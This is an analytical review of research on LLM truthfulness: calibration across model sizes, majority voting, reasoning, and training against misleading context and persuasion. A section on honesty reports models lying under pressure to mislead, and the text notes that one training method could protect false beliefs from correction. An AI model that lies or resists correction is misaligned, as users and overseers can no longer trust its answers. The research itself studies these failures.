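| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 22.4% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.0% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.5% | 0.13 |
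| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.6% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 23.7% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.2% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.1% | 0.26 |

Calibration looks much better in the larger models, but their stated confidence hardly differs from that of the small ones. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model, both here and on a school science test. Shen concludes that calibration improves because accuracy rises towards a fixed confidence. If a model is overconfident throughout, its accuracy and calibration error add up to its average confidence. In the table, that sum is 0.86 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.91 for the largest, which supports Shen's conclusion.

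A larger model would be badly calibrated again on harder questions if its stated confidence stayed the same while its accuracy fell. This matters most for obscure facts that only larger models can recall.

In Qwen2.5, stated confidence became slightly better at separating correct answers from wrong ones as model size increased. The AUC rose steadily from 0.48 at 0.5B, no better than guessing, to 0.63 at 14B. Llama showed no clear rise.

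Correcting the numbers afterwards can also fail for the smallest models. The standard method, temperature scaling, converts a confidence *c* with a single constant *T*:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

When *c* is above one half, the logarithm is positive and stays positive when divided by a positive *T*, so the corrected confidence also stays above one half. A model that is right 22.4% of the time but always more than 50% confident must therefore have a calibration error above 0.276. Qwen2.5 0.5B reached 0.283. A method that also adds a constant inside the function reduced the error to 0.06. But it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't make the wrong ones easier to identify.

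Shen then asked when a model could safely answer on its own and leave its least confident cases to a person. At a 20% error limit, only Qwen2.5 14B qualified on TruthfulQA. It answered 44% of the questions itself and got 14% of those wrong. No model qualified at a 10% limit.

### Whether honesty follows accuracy

Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more compute were more accurate but tended to be less honest. Under pressure to mislead, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answer matched their judgment 84% of the time.

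Part of the negative trend may come from the way they score honesty. A model can only lie about something on which it has a consistent belief, and they count cases without one as not lying. The share of lies is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{lie}) = P(\text{belief}) \times P(\text{lie} \mid \text{belief})$$

Ren and colleagues also found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. In a hypothetical example, a small model has a belief in 50% of cases and a large one in 90%, and both lie in 40% of the cases where they have one. The small model lies in 20% of all cases and the large one in 36%, so their honesty scores would be 80% and 64%, although they lie at the same rate when they have a belief.

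The evidence is stronger against the opposite claim, that larger models are more honest as well as more accurate. If that were true, the most accurate models should rarely lie, but no model the researchers charted was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Tuning also changes honesty at a fixed size. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model and a parameter count, but V3 lied in 54% of cases and R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, lied in 43%.

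### More answers instead of more parameters

Developers can also spend more computation on each question by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports that polling many models, or one model many times, usually does not make answers more truthful. "Scale" in the title refers to this added computation, not to the number of parameters.

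Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Consensus is Not Verification*, apparently an earlier version of the same paper. They asked five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters questions with two possible answers, and drew 25 answers per model at each of two temperatures. The questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training. Neither a simple majority nor four more elaborate rules, such as weighting votes by stated confidence, consistently beat a single answer. Pooling 125 answers from all five models didn't help either.

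The arithmetic of voting shows why. If each of *n* samples is right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With 25 samples, the majority answer is correct 85% of the time if *p* = 0.6 and 15% of the time if *p* = 0.4. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already gives more often, so in a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy stays at 50%. Questions about popular misconceptions are likely to be of the second kind, where the model is usually wrong.

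Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much polling them helps. On 53% of the competition maths problems that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. They also agreed more than chance would predict when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave them random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D, so shared factual errors are not the only cause. Agreement among several real AI systems is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses, and a model in the fake-consensus tests can reasonably give it less weight.

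The researchers consider two-option questions the most favourable case for voting, but these questions have one disadvantage, which is that every wrong vote goes to the same answer. When wrong votes are split among several answers, the correct answer may win with far less than half the votes. This may explain why agreement between independently trained models can identify correct solutions to reasoning problems better than a model trained to grade each step, as *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports.

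Choosing more varied models for a majority vote improves accuracy on TruthfulQA only slightly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), majority votes by groups of models were correct on 84.8% of the questions, compared with 85.5% for groups chosen because their members seemed to work more differently from one another.

Longer reasoning is another way to use more computation, but its effect is hard to separate from that of size because reasoning models usually also differ in data and tuning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) avoids this problem by testing each of two models with and without a chain of reasoning. With reasoning, wrong answers matched each other more often. In principle this makes voting less useful, but the evidence that it did in practice was weak (*p* = 0.10). Reasoning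 also does not reliably help with misleading material. Fang, Cao and colleagues found in *When Slower Isn’t Truer* that models that reason at length were more prone to invent plausible falsehoods when images were incomplete or misleading.

### From open models to frontier systems

The best current models far outperform the open models used in most size sweeps, but they still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First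 Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Much of this drop follows from multiplying probabilities. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The result still matters to anyone who relies on a model repeatedly, because a single score of 97% doesn't show how often a longer task will include an error.

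The exam is indirect evidence about truthfulness because visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and most of the tasks involve neither misconceptions nor pressure. Kelly and colleagues also built the prompts from seeds that at least one of five recent models had failed at least once in four tries. This selection, like the filtering of questions in TruthfulQA, makes the scores lower than they would be on a random set of easy tasks.

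Tests under pressure show that frontier models can share the weaknesses of open ones. In the experiment with fabricated evidence, GPT-5's belief in false claims rose about as much as Qwen2.5-32B's. Models from the same developer can also differ widely in how often they adopt a user's answer, as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did. Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of that difference comes from scale.

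The comparisons in this section vary in how well they isolate size:

| Comparison | What differs | Value as evidence about size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 from 350M to 175B on TruthfulQA | Mainly size | Good, but for old models without instruction tuning |
| PaLM from 1B to 540B on the contest tasks | Size, plus much less training text for the 1B model | Fairly good, but with only four sizes |
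| Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 14B in Shen's test | Size, possibly details of data and tuning | Fairly good |
| Llama and Gemma in Shen's test | Size, plus model generation in Llama and amount of training text in Gemma | Moderate |
| The 27 models of Ren and colleagues | Size, data, tuning and developer | Weak |
| Repeated answers from one model | Number of samples | None |
| One model with and without reasoning | Reasoning | None |
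| The 18 models in Humanity's First Exam | Size, data, tuning and reasoning, mostly undisclosed | Very weak |

Even a clear trend can mislead when extended far beyond the models tested. Lin and colleagues drew a straight line through the InstructGPT results and projected that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, though they expected actual progress to be faster. Qwen2.5 7B, with less than a ten-billionth as many parameters, scored 69% in Shen's test. The scoring methods differ, and newer models may have seen the questions in training, since the test has been public since 2021. But better data and tuning, which a projection from model size doesn't account for, probably explain much of the gap.

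Researchers who study small models often give a similar warning. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), which tested how groups of models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters influence one another's beliefs, cautions that its findings may not carry over to GPT, Claude or Gemini. One obstacle is that the method needs token probabilities, which the developers of those models often don't fully release.

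Open-model sweeps are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses to look for in frontier systems than for predicting how severe those weaknesses will be. A direct test would give every model in one frontier family the same questions with and without interference, both before and after instruction tuning. At present only the developers could run this test, because only they have the untuned models and know the parameter counts.

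## Training and prompting methods tested at a fixed size

Changing a model's training or prompt can improve its robustness to misleading information more than moving up a size does. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, measured how often a misleading comment, such as a forum reply or an answer-key note, turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This happened to 35.0% of Qwen3-4B's correct answers and 27.1% of Qwen3-8B's. Further training lowered the 4B model's rate to 16.3%, and adding a warning to its prompt lowered it to 18.3%. Size also mattered in Qwen2.5, where the rate fell from 50.1% at 0.5B to 20.1% at 7B, but it was no lower at 14B (22.9%).

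### Structure-aware training

Xu and colleagues developed a training method to make newly learned facts more robust. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had failed to answer correctly and taught them to the model in three ways. Two of these, answer-based and knowledge-based augmentation, used ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 question-answer pairs. Answer-based augmentation rewords the question and answer many times, while knowledge-based augmentation also draws on supporting information about the fact.

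The third method, structure-aware training, has four steps:

1. The researchers make two copies of the model that answer-based augmentation produced. The "teacher" stays frozen, so its parameters no longer change, while the "student" keeps training.
2. They put a passage before each question. Some passages are about related facts, written by an AI model from the neighbour questions. Others are unrelated web text.
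3. The teacher receives the bare question, and the student receives the passage and the question.
4. Training adjusts the student until its answer probabilities match the teacher's.

The mismatch between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where *x* is the question, *c* the passage and *y* a possible answer:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y P_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{student}}(y \mid c, x)}$$

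Suppose the teacher gives Newton 95% and Leibniz 5%. If a passage moves the student to 50% each, the divergence is about 0.49. If the student gives Newton 90% and Leibniz 10%, the divergence is about 0.02. It is zero only when the student matches the teacher's 95% and 5%, as if the passage were not there.

The table shows accuracy on the 100 facts.

| Training | No interference | Peer test | Source test | Average of the two tests |
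| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.8% | 8.2% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| Answer-based augmentation | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% | 30.9% |
| Knowledge-based augmentation | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% | 33.4% |
| Structure-aware training | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% | 60.6% |

Structure-aware training beat the best baseline under interference by 27 points. With 100 facts, the standard error of that difference is at most about 7 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

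Xu and colleagues report a reduction in brittleness of "approximately 30%". This seems to refer to percentage points, since the gains in average accuracy over the two baselines are 27 and 30 points. If brittleness means the accuracy drop, the relative reduction is larger. The drop was 32.4 points with structure-aware training, which is 38% smaller than the 52.0-point drop with knowledge-based augmentation and 47% smaller than the 61.5-point drop with answer-based augmentation.

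Part of the gain may come from extra training. The student had about twice as much training as the baselines because it started from a model that had already finished answer-based training. Structure-aware training then used 30,000 examples once, which equals the baselines' three passes through 10,000 examples. A fairer baseline would continue answer-based training for just as long. Xu and colleagues also don't test the related and unrelated passages separately, so it is unclear whether the structure matters or whether any text before the question would have the same effect.

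The method may also teach a model to ignore its prompt. The passages in training are either unrelated or consistent with the right answer, so a student that disregarded all of them would match the teacher perfectly. It would also learn to hold on to the teacher's mistakes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the method to protect false information from correction. In their checks of general ability, scores on MMLU and a maths test stayed close to those of the baselines, but neither test measures whether a model accepts a correction from a document.

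### Resisting false context and still using true context

Other teams have trained models on the same principle. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Elson, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave the same with and without a leading cue, by matching either their outputs or their internal activations. Both versions reduced sycophancy equally well. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), the teacher sees a neutral exam question and the student sees the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added.

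Sun and colleagues tested whether such training also makes a model worse at using correct information. They wrote four versions of each of 1,000 questions, one with the question alone and three that added a misleading, correct or irrelevant comment. They trained two small models with direct preference optimization, using either only the misleading prompts or equal shares of all four versions. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B.

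| Training | Question alone | Misleading comment | Correct comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% |
| Misleading prompts only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% |
| All four kinds | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% |

Both kinds of training improved resistance to misleading comments by about the same amount, so a test with only false comments would not have shown the difference between them. After training on misleading prompts only, the model did much worse with a correct comment than with none. It had learned to go against comments rather than just ignore them, since ignoring them would have kept its score near 71%. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3-4B, where accuracy with correct comments fell from 98.1% to 95.4%.

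Balanced training avoided this damage but did not make the Llama model better at using correct comments, which raised its accuracy by 9 points before training and 8 points after. The training target was the right answer in all four versions, so the model did not need to learn to distinguish correct comments from misleading ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports the same limitation.

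### Chain-of-thought and reflection

Xu and colleagues repeated their stress tests with two prompting methods, which require no retraining. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons in writing before it answers. In reflection, it answers and then receives a second prompt to reconsider. The table gives the relative accuracy drop for low-NCB facts (the bottom 35%).

| Model | Peers: direct answer | Peers: chain-of-thought | Peers: reflection | Sources: direct answer | Sources: chain-of-thought | Sources: reflection |
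| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 31.6% | 23.0% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.8% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 24.3% | 40.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | 22.6% | not tested | 15.4% | 22.1% | not tested | 15.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3% | 33.0% | 17.9% | 19.3% | 22.6% | 14.5% |

Chain-of-thought made the drop larger in five of six comparisons, which fits Wan and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning builds on the premises in the prompt. The drop also grew for well-connected (high-NCB) facts, rising from 14.6% to 33.9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B in the source test.

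With chain-of-thought, accuracy fell as the number of misleading items grew from one to about three, then partly recovered at seven to nine. Xu and colleagues compare this to people rejecting messages that are too far from their own views. The comparison is loose, because a wrong answer such as "Leibniz" is no further from the truth when more peers give it.

Reflection reduced the drop in seven of eight comparisons, and by almost half for Qwen3-30B-A3B in the peer test. But Xu and colleagues report results for reflection only with misleading material present, so it is unknown how many correct answers a model would abandon if asked to reconsider without it.

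Reflection also narrowed the gap between high-NCB and low-NCB facts in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. Higher overall scores may explain most of this narrowing. In the peer test, Qwen3-30B-A3B's gap shrank from 11.6 to 6.9 points, but the odds ratio barely changed, from 1.93 to 1.86.

### Models that reason by default

When both answered directly, the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B had a smaller drop than the ordinary version, but it was tested on its own selection of facts and declined more low-NCB questions. If it declined more than about 8% of those questions in the peer test and the ordinary version declined none, it answered a smaller share of them correctly than the ordinary version did. Declining is still better than giving a false answer, so the Thinking version may be more truthful without retaining more facts.

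Prompting alone may not produce this kind of caution in small models. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examines 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading misleading passages. The models repeated the planted answer in 59.6% of cases and answered correctly in 4.3%. When given the correct passage, they answered 53% to 73% of the same questions correctly, but this doesn't measure how many they could have answered from memory.

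Evidence from other models gives little reason to expect reasoning to help in general. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compares three Claude models and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off, which keeps the parameters the same. In both modes, the models treated sources with impossible statistics almost exactly like sources with valid ones.

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a reasoning model conformed more than one that doesn't reason by default. After one round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, the correlation between their answers rose from about 0.91 to 0.98. Among copies of Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't reason by default, it fell from about 0.96 to 0.91. However, the models come from different generations. Qwen3-8B was also right 87% of the time on its own, compared with 56% for Qwen2.5-7B, and agreement does less harm when most copies are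 right.

### When the benefit of size depends on tuning

Training can also change how much a model gains from being larger. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoding-Level Taboo* without changing the prompt. Whenever a model was about to begin a new word, their software blocked its most probable choice, so it had to use the next most probable one. They then measured retention, the share of problems the model normally solved that it still solved under this constraint. The table shows retention on grade-school maths in Qwen2.5.

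| Size | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 6% | 6% |
| 7B | 8% | 48% |
| 32B | 59% | 93% |
| 72B | 39% | 85% |

Tuning made no difference at 0.5B but a large one from 7B upwards. The tuned models did better even though the constraint forced them to use less probable words, because they gave higher probabilities to the words they would normally use. In Llama 3.1, however, tuning hardly helped at 8B, where accuracy under the constraint was 14% of its normal level in the base model and 16% in the tuned one. At 70B, tuning raised this figure from 36% to 75%.

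The researchers ran the largest models in compressed form and asked each only 100 questions. The tuned Qwen model's decline from 32B to 72B could easily be noise, but the base model's 20-point decline is less likely to be.

These results concern sustaining a line of reasoning, and when models failed, they often repeated themselves endlessly instead of forming a wrong belief. On trivia questions, which are closer to the facts in Xu and colleagues' tests, tuned and base models differed little at any size. So there is no reason to assume the same tuning would protect a remembered fact from a false claim.

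*When Context Misleads* tests this more closely, because its prompts contain false rules. One prompt gives the rule that force is mass times final velocity divided by time, along with three worked examples. The model must then find the actual average force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8.

The researchers trained Qwen3 base models on a mix of prompts with rules that applied to the question and prompts with rules that did not. They also tried symbol tuning, an existing method that replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols so the model must rely on the examples. The table shows the share of factual answers among those that matched either the facts or the false rule.

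| Size | Base model | After symbol tuning | After mixed training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 27.7% | 26.4% | 27.4% |
| 8B | 27.5% | 9.8% | 34.0% |
| 14B | 24.1% | 8.3% | 36.9% |

The untrained models scored within 4 points of each other, but the 14B model's score differed by almost 29 points depending on which of the two kinds of training it received. Both kinds had larger effects on larger models, whether they helped or hurt. Mixed training also improved ordinary learning from examples at every size, so the models were still using the prompt. Even after this training, the 14B model followed the false rule more often than the facts. Llama 3.1 8B gained 23 points, more than any of the Qwen models, so differences between model families can outweigh the effect of size.

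### Fine-tuning against persuasion

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found even larger differences between families. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer over up to four turns. After each turn, they asked the question again in a separate check. Robustness is the share of cases in which the model did not abandon an initially correct answer.

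They then tried two defences. One was an instruction to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". The other was fine-tuning each model on 400 cases in which persuasion had succeeded, to teach it to recognize rhetorical tactics. The table shows robustness in a separate test of 100 cases per model.

| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
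| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |

Fine-tuning raised robustness by 30 points in Qwen2.5 72B but by only 2 in Qwen2.5 7B, and it hardly helped either Llama model. For Llama 3.3 70B, adding one sentence to the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini's result isn't directly comparable, because it was fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, while the open models were fine-tuned with a method that trains a small set of added parameters. All the arguments in the test were for wrong answers, so a model that no longer changes its answer in response to any argument, right or wrong, could also score 98.6%.

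Without any defence, Qwen2.5 7B was more robust than the 72B model on the full set of questions (49.3% against 32.5%). Huang and colleagues suggest that more extensive alignment training may make larger models more agreeable. Most of the difference came from the hate speech questions, which are partly a matter of judgment. On general facts, the 72B model did slightly better (60.7% against 57.9%).

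Asking models for a confidence score with each answer made them less robust in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, although the researchers had thought it might help. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B mostly improved, while Qwen2.5 72B got worse in every condition.

### Whether any method closes the gap at several sizes

None of these methods has closed the gap between high-NCB and low-NCB facts at several model sizes. Reflection comes nearest, but all four models in that test have about 30 billion parameters, and low-NCB facts remained weaker in each. Xu and colleagues tested structure-aware training on one model and on facts it had just learned, so their results don't show whether the training would strengthen isolated facts a model already knows. The experiments with false rules and persuasion compared models of different sizes but did not separate well-connected facts from isolated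 ones.

A suitable test would train every Qwen2.5 model from 1.5B to 72B on the same low-NCB facts, comparing structure-aware training with ordinary training of the same length. It would also include prompts that correct a model's mistakes.
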